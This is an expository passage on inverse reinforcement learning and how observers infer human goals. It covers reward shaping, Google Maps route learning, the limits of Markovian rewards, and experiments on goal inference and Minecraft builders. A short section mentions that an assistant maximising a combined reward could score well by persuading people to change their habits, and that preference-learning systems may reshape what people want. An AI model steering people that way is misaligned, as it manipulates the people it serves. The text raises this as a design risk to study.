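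$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole walk, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all of them cancel except the one at the start:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

For potential-based shaping to preserve the optimal policy in a task that ends, the potential must be zero in every state where the task can end. Shaping then changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the differences between action values stay the same and softmax choices don't change either.

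For a kitchen-seeker, let Φ be minus the number of steps in the shortest route to the kitchen. With γ = 1, a step towards the kitchen now earns 0 and a step away from it earns −2. The left-hand route totals 0. The right-hand route starts with two steps away from the kitchen, so it totals −4. The gap is still 4, as it was when the totals were −3 and −7. The original reward function seems to describe a person who dislikes walking, and the new one a person who dislikes moving away from the kitchen, but both lead to exactly the same behaviour.

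Two reward functions can also differ in how they reward chance outcomes and still produce the same behaviour. Suppose one person enjoys it when an unreliable card reader works at once (+2) and hates it when it sticks (−2), while another, whose rewards are otherwise the same, doesn't care. If the reader works half the time, the average is 0 for both of them and they behave identically. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that two reward functions rank every policy in the same order only if some combination of shaping, positive scaling and average-preserving changes like this one turns one into the other.

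An observer learns less from a perfect agent than from one that makes mistakes, because a perfect agent reveals only which actions are best. If it is heading for the kitchen, it will turn left whether turning right reduces its reward by 4 or by 40. Someone who follows the softmax rule turns right far less often when the reduction is 40, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how strongly they prefer turning left.

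In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare these reward functions to an active and a passive sentence that describe the same event. In their view, numerical rewards such as 7 have meaning only through the preferences they produce.

### When the building changes

The choice between equivalent rewards doesn't matter if the observer only wants to predict what the kitchen-seeker will do in the same building, but it can matter once something changes.

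Suppose the office gets a second coffee machine, two steps to the right of the junction, and either machine will do. With a reward of −1 per step, the new machine is better, because reaching it gives a total of −2 and reaching the old kitchen gives −3. But an observer who had settled on the shaped reward (0 for steps towards the old kitchen and −2 for steps away) would calculate −4 for the new machine and 0 for the old kitchen, and predict that the person turns left. The shaping was harmless only while the task had to end in the kitchen, where the potential was zero.

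The card reader causes a similar problem. If a repair makes it work nine times in ten, the average reward for the person who minds rises from 0 to 1.6, and they will now walk an extra step to use that door, while the indifferent person won't. Their behaviour before the repair did not show this difference. Observed behaviour also doesn't restrict the reward for things that never happen in the observed building, such as walking through a wall where someone later puts a door.

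Watching the same person in several buildings can therefore help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites Cao and colleagues' result that combining data from several environments reduces the ambiguity. This approach assumes that the person's reward function is the same in every building.

### What Google Maps learned from drivers

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2024) tests these ideas on a much larger scale by treating the world's road network as an MDP with about 200 million states. Each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn. Every turn has a reward of zero or less, and the trip ends at a destination with a reward of zero, as at the junction. The general preferences are the same for all trips, and only the destination changes.

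This separation is why the system learns a reward instead of copying drivers. A policy copied from drivers would need separate instructions for every combination of road and destination. With a reward function, the system can calculate and store one number per turn in advance, then use an ordinary route search to find the best path for each request.

The 110 million training trips came from people using navigation during a two-week period. The average trip was 9.7 km long and covered about 100 stretches of road. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, one for each possible turn from one stretch to the next. The final system added a small neural network that used general features such as expected travel time, speed limit, surface and road type. Training took 1.4 years of processor time, spread over many graphics processors.

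The researchers measured how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the driver took. Worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of the time. Adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and the learned reward raised it to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16% over the hand-tuned version. The 24% figure that Rawat and Rust also quote is for mopeds and scooters in only nine test cities.

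Most of this gain came from learning about particular roads rather than general trade-offs between features. In the nine cities, a simple weighted sum of features matched 45.5% of drives, compared with 42.7% for the hand-tuned version. Using a separate number for every turn raised the match to 49.3%, and combining these numbers with the neural network raised it to 50.3%.

Some of those numbers do not represent preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the model learned a large positive correction for that stretch. This gave better directions, but the correction reflected an error in the map, not a preference for the road. An inferred reward can include corrections for any error in the observer's model of the world, and Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inferred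 rewards will not reflect what users want.

The model also learned different preferences in different regions, and a version trained in one region did worse in others. Its numbers for individual turns cannot transfer to a new city. Drivers with navigation switched on may be following the app's route, so part of what looks like their preference may come from the app's earlier suggestions.

In the experiments, the most accurate model of how drivers choose routes applied softmax to the next ten turns and assumed the best route after that. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many routes nearby and rely on an approximation further ahead. But this model was only slightly more accurate than standard maximum entropy IRL (50.3% against 50.1%), so the result is weak evidence about how drivers think.

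### "Never, whatever the detour"

The computer scientist Richard Sutton has proposed that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. This "reward hypothesis" usually concerns Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current step.

A walker might rank routes by their number of busy crossings and use time only to break ties. Researchers call such a ranking lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way, by first letter and then by second. This walker will take any detour, however long, to avoid a busy crossing, but with a weight of *w*, the model predicts that they will cross whenever the detour adds more than *w* minutes.

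Suppose a person has several objectives and a rule for combining them into a ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markovian reward can reproduce this ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, such a reward therefore cannot encode absolute priorities, thresholds ("as fast as possible, provided it is safe enough") or a rule that judges a policy by its worst aspect.

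The result concerns the ranking of all policies. A Markovian reward can always make one particular policy the best, as long as that policy is fixed and involves no randomness. This might be enough for a perfect agent. But people sometimes mistakenly take their second or third choice, and the observer needs to know how they rank those choices too in order to predict how often this happens.

A large enough weight can have the same effect as "never". If no detour in town takes more than an hour, a *w* of 61 minutes is enough. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies an exact version of this idea to motion planning. Each rule has a limited number of violation levels, so the method can combine them in a single score, with the most important rule in the leading digits and the less important ones in the digits after it. Violations of less important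 rules then can't outweigh a violation of a more important one, however many there are.

A large penalty cannot reproduce an absolute priority when risks can be arbitrarily small. Suppose a route saves 2 minutes but carries a 2% chance that roadworks will force the walker to use the crossing. At *w* = 61 the expected penalty is only 1.2 minutes, so the model predicts that the walker will take the risk, while someone with an absolute priority to avoid the crossing would refuse. If *w* is raised to 1,000, the model still predicts that the walker will accept any risk below 0.2% to save the same 2 minutes.

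Large weights also fit badly with softmax, because it allows for careless mistakes over a few minutes but makes them extremely unlikely over anything a person considers important. At *w* = 61 and β = 0.5, the probability that the walker will use the crossing to avoid a 10-minute detour is about one in 120 billion. If they use it once because they are on the phone, the observer will conclude that they never had this priority.

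### The axioms behind a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what has to be true of someone's preferences for a Markovian reward to represent them. They start with the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, by von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two prospects, even if only to find them equally good.
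- **Transitivity:** their preferences never go round in a circle.
- **Independence:** mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if one prospect lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.

The walker who never uses a busy crossing violates continuity. This walker prefers a quiet 5-minute route to a quiet 10-minute route, and prefers both to a 5-minute route with a busy crossing. Continuity requires some gamble between the two 5-minute routes to be exactly as good as the quiet 10-minute route. No such gamble exists, because the walker prefers the quiet 10-minute route to any gamble that might involve the crossing.

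A threshold on acceptable risk violates the independence axiom. Suppose someone wants the fastest route that has at most a 10% chance of making them miss a train. One route takes 20 minutes with a 4% risk, and the other takes 15 minutes with a 16% risk, so they choose the slower one. If there is also a 50% chance that a friend will offer them a lift that is certain to arrive on time, the risks fall to 2% and 8%, so they choose the faster route. The chance of a lift is the same for both routes, so under the independence axiom it should not change which one they prefer.

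*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that many biological drives have this form, because an animal has to keep its temperature or energy above some minimum rather than maximise it. A change in priorities is easier to handle: if food matters more to a person when they are hungry, the observer can include hunger in the state.

The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues add, concerns time. Putting the same experience *t* in front of two possible futures may shrink the difference between them by a discount factor, but must not reverse it. Together, the five axioms hold exactly when the utility *u* of a future has the form

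$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where *h* is whatever follows *t*. This is the familiar sum of discounted rewards, except that the discount may differ from one experience to another. They also published a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

These axioms apply to goals rather than behaviour. A person can pursue a coherent goal badly, so Bowling and colleagues do not count the well-known experiments on human irrationality as evidence against the axioms. This makes an observer's task harder, because someone whose choices violate an axiom might have a goal that no reward can express or might just be making mistakes.

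### Goals that depend on the past

Even a simple goal can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose someone walking through two doorways in a row prefers keeping to the same side at both over switching sides. If the rewards for left and right are L₁ and R₁ at the first doorway and L₂ and R₂ at the second, then L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂ must each be greater than both L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. This is impossible, because the first two totals add up to the same number as the last two.

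In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give "always move in the same direction" as an example of this problem. They also describe an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given environment whenever one exists. When they applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments, there were nearly always some sets with no suitable reward. Fewer sets had one when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. People's goals are not random sets of policies, so these results don't show how often the problem occurs in real life.

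Attitudes to risk can also depend on the past. If the reward is −1 per minute, a route that takes either 5 or 14 minutes with equal probability is better than one that always takes 10, because it takes 9.5 minutes on average. Many people would choose the certain 10 minutes. Economists usually model this by treating each extra minute as worse than the one before. But Skalse and Abate show that if γ is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can transform the total in this way for every possible history. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much time has already passed, which a Markovian reward cannot take into account.

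Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it will pick the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if it remembers the first result.

A Markovian reward can express all three goals if the state includes more information, such as which side the person chose at the first doorway, how long they have been walking or how much reward they have already received. The reward can then penalise switching sides or give later minutes a larger penalty.

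However, Abel and colleagues point out that rewards that depend on the whole history become much harder to learn as the history gets longer. Adding more history to the state also leaves the observer with more possible explanations for the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. If utility can depend on the whole sequence, the person may have wanted to buy exactly ten apples followed by two oranges. That explanation fits the data perfectly but gives the observer no basis for predicting what the person will buy on the next visit.

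### Goals about what is possible

Some people care about what they could do, even if they never do it. For example, someone without a key may avoid every door that locks behind them because they want to be able to get back to their desk, though they may not intend to go back.

In any one building, an ordinary reward can express this goal by penalising each of those doors. But if somebody changes the locks, the penalties will be on the wrong doors. Skalse and Abate prove that for goals that really depend on what is possible, no single ordinary reward works in all environments. An observer who inferred the penalties from behaviour would predict this person perfectly until the locks changed, and might mistake the goal for a strange dislike of particular doors.

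Using several rewards at once can help with some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a Markovian reward with several components can pick out any set of deterministic policies, including the "same side" policies. The observer must then infer several reward functions from the same behaviour.

### Whether people have a stable reward at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often work out their preferences at the moment of choice, from reasons and values that may not have a common scale. This objection is more basic because everything so far has assumed that people have definite preferences and that the only difficulty is writing them down. In their example, someone has to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.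 This person may prefer neither option, yet not find them equally good.

If the two options were equally good, a slight improvement to one, such as an extra £10 a month in one country, would settle the choice, but it won't for someone who is really torn. A reward function cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Under the softmax rule, the person's hesitation would suggest that the values are close together or that β is low. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences of this kind.

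Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose a model with three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, tries to combine the results in a way that suits the situation, and then decides. The second stage can fail, which leaves some options unranked. This model seems closer to how people experience hard choices, but the researchers acknowledge that decisions alone may not reveal enough about the standards people use.

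A system that tries to learn people's preferences may also change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly creates preferences, and that a system which only aims to satisfy them cannot distinguish between respecting people and shaping what they come to want. If drivers grow fond of the roads an app keeps suggesting, the app's model of them will become more accurate, but the app won't serve them any better.

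The best answer to this objection is that a reward function can usefully summarise someone's preferences within a limited setting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this. They think that people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other within a particular context, and that reward-based methods suit systems with a narrow scope. In choosing a route to work, for example, the walker's 3 to 6 minutes may hold on dry mornings but not on wet evenings, when they won't accept even a 2-minute detour. The observer can then add the weather to the state or use a separate weight for wet evenings, and either way the reward function will still predict tomorrow's walk.

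It is riskier to join many such summaries into one large reward function and have an assistant maximise it. If dry mornings have higher rewards than wet evenings, the assistant could score well by persuading the walker to go out only in the morning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing assistants that have preferences within each context but none between contexts, so the assistants have no reason to steer people from one context to another. They say it is still unclear how to do this at scale.

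## How the model fares against people's judgements and behaviour

A reward function predicts a person's future behaviour only if the person pursues it roughly as the model assumes. There are two kinds of evidence for this assumption, and they are easy to confuse. Some experiments show that observers interpret people's behaviour as if the assumption were true, while other experiments compare the model with what people actually do.

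Many people can share a belief about how others behave and still be wrong. Everyone in an office might expect their colleagues to take the shortest way to the kitchen, even if few of them do. A designer who wants people to find a robot's movements easy to interpret therefore needs a model of what observers expect, whereas a robot that has to work out where a colleague is going needs a model of how people actually walk.

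### Aliens in a maze

The best-known evidence about observers comes from three experiments by Baker and colleagues. In the first, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving around a grid with a wall and three possible goals, marked A, B and C. The researchers told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, with the dot's path so far still visible. Participants then picked the most likely goal and rated how likely the other two were relative to it. The researchers varied the wall, the path and the position of C to make 99 animations.

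In some animations the wall was solid, and in others it had a gap. A was in the upper right corner and B in the lower right. If an alien went round the top of a solid wall, participants rated A and B about equally likely, because both required the same detour. If it took the same path past a wall with a gap, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. An observer can make this distinction only by considering what the alien could have done instead.

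Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. The fixed-goal model assumes that the alien has one goal throughout and treats any detour as noise. The changing-goal model gives the alien some chance of switching to another goal after each step. The subgoal model allows it to visit one other place on the way to its final goal. These three models use the softmax rule, with a cost for each step. The fourth, a simpler last-movement heuristic, assumes that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards.

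The junction example shows how the changing-goal model works. If the goal is fixed and β = 0.5, a person who steps left, turns back and walks past the junction to the right still has a 27% chance of wanting the kitchen. If the person instead has a one-in-four chance after each step of choosing again between the kitchen and the exit, the same walk leaves a 14% chance that they want the kitchen, because the step to the left may have served a goal they have since dropped. An observer who used only the last movement would put the chance at 12%.

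The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with the participants' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Model | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: goal at an earlier moment | Experiment 3: next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

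In the first experiment, the last-movement heuristic did almost as well as the changing-goal model, because most of the animations had an obvious interpretation. The differences came mainly from animations in which the wall had a gap. When an alien had gone round such a wall and its latest steps were equally consistent with A and B, the heuristic rated the two goals about the same, while people still favoured A. If the alien then turned sharply towards B, people changed their minds at once, but the fixed-goal model continued to favour A.

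The fixed-goal model fitted best with a β of 0.5, compared with 2 for the changing-goal model, because it could account for detours only as greater carelessness by the aliens. An observer who considers too few kinds of goal can therefore mistake a change of mind for irrationality.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and then rated what the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point on it. The fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly because they must give the same answer for every point on a path. The changing-goal model fitted best, with a β of 0.5 and a switching probability of 0.65, compared with 2 and 0.25 in the first experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that the difference may be partly due to their instructions, which told participants that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go".

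In the third experiment, 23 participants saw up to four complete routes by the same alien, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. One was direct and the other passed through a particular square. When the earlier routes had all made an unnecessary detour through that square, people expected the alien to go there again, and they became more confident with each example. Larger detours also strengthened this expectation. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each detour as a change of goal, so earlier detours did not lead it to predict the same detour next time.

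These results are strong evidence that people take the available alternatives into account when they interpret movement. They are weaker evidence for any particular model, because the best model differed between experiments and the researchers chose its parameters to fit the ratings. A full theory would have to explain when people look for subgoals and when they assume a change of mind.

The experiments also provide no evidence about how people walk, because the researchers designed the aliens' paths. The fitted β of 2 describes how reliable participants expected an alien to be.

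### Looking for a truck that isn't there

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied agents who, unlike the aliens, might not know where everything was. In their main example, a student leaves an office to buy lunch from one of three food trucks, which serve Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. The campus has only two parking spots for the trucks. The student can see the Korean truck in the nearer spot, but a building hides the other spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

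Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and expected to find it behind the building, although the Mexican truck never appears. A model in which the student already knows where the trucks are cannot explain the walk, because the student would have gone straight to the Korean truck.

The researchers therefore used a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which adds probabilities for whatever the agent cannot see. The model calculates what is visible from each place, updates the student's probabilities when something new comes into view, and applies the softmax rule to the expected value of each action, including the penalty for walking. Working backwards from the student's actions gives joint probabilities for what the student wanted and initially believed.

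Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in such scenarios. Across 73 of them, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. In a version where the student knew everything, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. In a version with no penalty for walking, they were 0.75 and 0.10. The penalty matters because a long walk is evidence of a strong desire only if the student would rather not walk.

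A simple rule based on the direction of movement did almost as well as the full model on beliefs, with a correlation of 0.77, but reached only 0.62 on desires. The rule also needed ten weights that the researchers fitted to people's ratings. The full model did well on desires almost entirely because it distinguished seven broad types of scenario, such as "went to look and came back". Within each type, its predictions about desires were almost unrelated to people's ratings.

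Baker and colleagues created 78 scenarios but left five out of the analysis because the behaviour was not consistent with a rational agent. The results therefore don't show how well the model matches people's judgements of such behaviour, where an error model would matter most.

A second experiment is a stronger test, because the researchers had not designed the model for it. Participants could not see the food carts but watched a person search for them. They knew which food the person liked best and had to infer where the carts were. If the person looked at one spot, moved on to a second and then returned to the first, people inferred that the first spot had the second-best cart and the second had a better one that was closed. The model's correlation with people's answers was 0.91, while the movement rule's was only 0.61, even with 48 fitted weights.

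### When there are too many plans to consider

Maze and food-truck tasks offer few sensible routes, so an observer can easily compare them. Comparing routes is harder when there are many ways to reach each goal. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) showed 47 people in Japan an agent collecting parts to make an item. The grid held several copies of each part, so the agent could make the same item in many ways. Participants saw a section of the agent's path and rated four items it might be trying to make.

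Full inverse planning compares the path with every possible plan. If the agent could have collected the parts for an item with less effort elsewhere, the path counts as evidence against that item. But an observer can only draw this inference if they notice the easier plan, and they may miss it when there are many combinations of parts. Nakahashi and Yamada therefore built an alternative model that gives extra weight to plans the agent could finish with little effort from its current position, because these are the easiest to predict.

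The alternative model had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.77 for the full inverse planning model. The full model also tended to fit worse when the agent had more types of part left to collect. However, because the researchers designed the nine tasks to make the two models favour different items, the gap would probably be smaller in everyday situations. A few participants matched the full model better than the alternative, which suggests that some people consider more plans than others.

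The model's close fit in simple mazes may not carry over to complicated tasks. For example, someone watching a colleague prepare for a meeting might infer the colleague's aims from whatever the colleague seems closest to finishing, without asking whether there was a quicker way to do it.

### Expecting people to be too rational

People can also agree well on what someone wants but predict poorly what that person will do. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, found this combination in language models. They asked models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to predict people's choices between gambles, and compared the predictions with a large set of real choices.

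One simple standard of rational choice is expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. By this standard, a 50% chance of £100 is worth £50, so it is better than a certain £45, but many people would still take the £45. The language models predicted choices that followed expected value more closely than people's choices did.

Liu and colleagues also asked the language models to infer from people's choices what they wanted. The models' answers correlated highly with those of human participants, even though the models had not captured how people choose. The researchers' explanation is that people also assume others are rational when they interpret behaviour.

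These models date from 2024, and current ones may predict choices better because they are much more capable. But the result shows that agreement with human observers is not enough to validate a model of behaviour, since the observers may make the same mistake as the model.

### Recovering goals from movement

A better test uses behaviour whose goal the researchers already know. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* did this in its cursor study, testing its observer on 194 human movements not used to calibrate it. The observer identified the correct target 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three quarters.

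The observer applies an exponential (softmax) rule to the difference between the user's input and the best input for each target. This difference is 0.7 times the error in direction plus 0.3 times the error in strength. The researchers set β to 10, so an input 30 degrees off the direct line to a target has about one-fortieth of the weight of an input of the same strength aimed straight at it. The observer also smooths its probabilities over time and corrects them using known examples, so its accuracy isn't due to the softmax rule alone.

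These results support the model for short, practised movements towards visible targets. These movements take little planning, and most of people's errors are small wobbles around a straight line, which is close to what the model assumes.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test with simulated walkers. Each walker heads for one of 24 places and may wrongly believe that some of them are closed. One observer bases its starting probabilities on how often the walker has visited each place before, then updates them with a softmax likelihood for each step. The researchers compared this observer with several neural networks trained on 2,040 simulated walks.

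After half of the path, the softmax observer identified the destination 34.8% of the time, compared with 36.3% for the best network and 12.3% for guessing from past visits alone. When the walkers' preferences were unlike those in the training data, the softmax observer was right more often than the network (40.4% compared with 36.1%). At the end of the path in the original test, the softmax observer was right 93.1% of the time and the network 55.6%. The network's final score is low partly because it averages over all the positions in the path and so gives little weight to where the walker stops.

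In this comparison, the simulated walkers take nearly the shortest route, as the softmax observer assumes, and the researchers tuned the observer's β on other walks from the same simulator. For these reasons, the comparison does not show that softmax describes people, and Doering and colleagues treat the softmax observer's score as an approximate upper limit on what any observer could achieve in this setting.

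At the halfway point, even an observer with a nearly correct model of the walker was wrong roughly two-thirds of the time, because many destinations lay in similar directions. Accuracy depends heavily on how many goals there are and how soon the paths to them diverge, so the cursor observer's 91.2% at the same stage does not show that it had a better model of its users.

### Predicting what Minecraft players do

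Predicting people's actions is a stricter test than inferring their goals, because an observer can identify goals correctly while being badly wrong about how often people make mistakes. After a left turn at the junction, the kitchen is the more likely goal whether β is 0.1 or 2. But the model predicts that 40% of people heading for the kitchen will turn the wrong way if β is 0.1, and about one in 3,000 if β is 2.

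In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. The person built alone in half of the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the other half. A transparent blueprint showed the builder the finished house, so the researchers knew each person's goal.

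They then tested several models of the builder. Two learned to build houses by reinforcement learning, without data from human play, and received a reward of 1 for each correct change to the blocks and −1 for each incorrect one. One used a standard training method called PPO with a small bonus for unpredictability, which approximates the softmax rule. The other used AlphaZero, which combines learning with a search through possible future moves. Other models learned by imitation, training to predict the next action in the recorded sessions. A final group combined imitation with planning, using a method called piKL.

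The researchers scored predictions with cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Lower is better, and a perfect prediction scores zero. The measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose 12% of people heading for the kitchen turn the wrong way. With natural logarithms, a model with β = 0.5 scores 0.37, and one that gives each direction a 50% chance scores 0.69. A model with β = 2 does worse than both, scoring 0.95, because it gives wrong turns almost no probability.

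| Model of the builder | Cross-entropy with people building alone | Share of house finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, approximating softmax | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Best imitation model | 1.89 | 41% |
| Best mix of imitation and planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 1.89 corresponds to giving the person's actual action a probability of about 15%. A score of 6.85 corresponds to about one in 940, and the PPO model's 12.23 to about one in 200,000. The PPO model did worse than a model that gave equal probability to each of the game's more than 20,000 possible actions, which would score about 10.

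With β set to zero, softmax would score about 10, so a lower β could have improved on the PPO model's 12.23. The researchers trained the PPO model to build well rather than to match the recorded players. Its score is therefore stronger evidence against the assumption that people play almost perfectly than against the softmax rule itself. It remains unknown how close softmax could come to 1.89 with a β fitted to those players.

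The reward also leaves out many of people's preferences. Many orders of placing the blocks are about equally good, and a trained network can settle on one while a person prefers another. Someone might like to finish a wall before starting the next, or walk around the house to look at it. In five minutes, the reward-based models built nearly the whole house, while people built 42% of it.

The solo results come from only nine sessions, and four of the five players had used Minecraft before. The imitation models also had the advantage of training on sessions from the same collection, though not on the sessions used to test them. The gap between 12.23 and 1.89 is far too large for a few unusual sessions to explain, but the difference between 1.89 and 1.98 might not appear with other players.

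### Why accurate imitation built too slowly

The best imitation model predicted single actions better than any other, yet it built only about half as much as people did in ten minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. When the model builds a house by itself, each of its actions affects the situation it faces next. If it puts a block where no recorded player put one, it has no good example of what to do next, so another mistake becomes more likely. Cross-entropy does not capture this, because during the test the model predicts each action from a situation that a real person created.

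The mixed models deal with this by planning. They start with the imitation model's probabilities for each action, then search through possible future moves and favour those that bring the house closer to completion. A single setting controls how strongly the search can override imitation. When the researchers gave the search more influence, the model finished 82% of the house in ten minutes, but its cross-entropy rose to 2.28. When they gave the search less influence, the model finished 65% and its cross-entropy fell to 1.91. They chose an intermediate setting partly because it matched the speed of the human players, so the close match in the table is not independent evidence for the model.

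An assistant trained with this mixed model later helped 16 real people to build houses. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant. The assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst in simulations, but people did not try them, so the study does not directly show how much the mixed model improved the help people received.

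Earlier work had found similar problems with assuming that people play well. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) used a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves worked very well together. But when paired with a model that imitated human players, they did much worse than agents trained to work with that model. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people.

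### Mistakes that persist

The Minecraft results also suggest that people's actions depend on more than the current state of the house. When the researchers removed the imitation model's memory of earlier steps, its cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13. When they removed the player's previous action from its input, it rose to 2.40. Memory could help by revealing, for example, how skilled a player is or which part of the house they are working on. The standard softmax model cannot use this information, because it treats slips at different steps as independent.

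Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan had already proposed a way to model errors that stay consistent over time, called the Boltzmann policy distribution. It applies the exponential rule to whole policies instead of single actions:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta\, J(\pi))$$

Here *J*(π) is the total reward the person can expect from following policy π. In effect, the person draws one policy at the start and keeps to it. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but someone with a bad policy will keep making the same mistakes.

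Suppose an observer knows that someone wants to reach the kitchen, and considers only two policies, "always turn left" and "always turn right". If β = 0.5 and a single walk has a value of −3 when turning left and −7 when turning right, the observer starts with an 88% chance that the person always turns left. If the person turns right on the first morning, the observer predicts a right turn every morning after that. Under the ordinary softmax rule, the observer would still predict a 12% chance of a right turn, even after a hundred mornings of right turns.

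Treating errors as consistent also keeps an observer who doesn't know the goal from becoming too confident. An observer who counts ten right turns at the junction as separate evidence becomes almost certain that the person wants the exit. But if the person is following one of the two fixed policies, and the observer never sees where they end up, turns after the first add no evidence. Starting from even odds, with β = 0.5, the odds for the exit stay at 7.4 to one however many mornings the person turns right.

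A real task has too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained neural networks to generate likely ones and update their probabilities as the person acts. In Overcooked, this method predicted people's actions about as well as imitation models, while using much less human data. It can adapt to a person's habits during a single game, whereas an imitation model needs recordings of people playing before it can predict anything.

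The method still assumes that the more reward a habit loses, the less common it is. This seems reasonable for someone who takes a slightly longer way to the kitchen, but less so for someone who doesn't know that a shorter way exists, because people who are unaware of a loss won't try to avoid it.

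## Mistakes from false beliefs, forgetting and limited attention

Someone who doesn't know about a shorter way to the kitchen may still choose well among the ways they do know. Several models of human error build on this idea. They assume that people act well, or nearly well, according to their own picture of the world, but that the picture is wrong. A person may have a false belief about what their actions do, may have forgotten something, or may have left something out when making a plan. (People can also have the right picture and not look far enough ahead in it.)

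The standard model cannot represent this kind of false belief, because it uses the same transition probabilities for how the building works and what the person expects. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and often make it for convenience. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers decide whether to continue partly based on what they expect from the next episode, but it is unclear how to specify those expectations. The researchers instead used the episodes that actually followed, which in effect assumes that readers' expectations are right on average.

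### A passage that the person thinks is locked

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the person at the junction believes the left-hand passage is locked, although it is open. Someone who believes this turns right whatever they want, because the long way round is the only way to the kitchen they think they have. Everyone else follows the softmax rule with β = 0.5. The likelihoods of a right turn are then

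$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{kitchen}) = 0.8 \times 0.12 + 0.2 \times 1 \approx 0.30$$

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{exit}) = 0.8 \times 0.88 + 0.2 \times 1 \approx 0.90$$

If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person's goal is the kitchen falls to about 0.25 after a right turn. It would fall to 0.12 if everyone knew the passage was open. A left turn still raises the probability to 0.88, because only people who think the passage is open turn left.

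The right turn also raises the probability that the person thinks the passage is locked, from 0.2 to 0.33. If the observer then learns that the person wanted the kitchen, this probability rises to 0.68. An assistant could help someone with this false belief by telling them that the passage is open, whereas someone who had merely slipped would already know.

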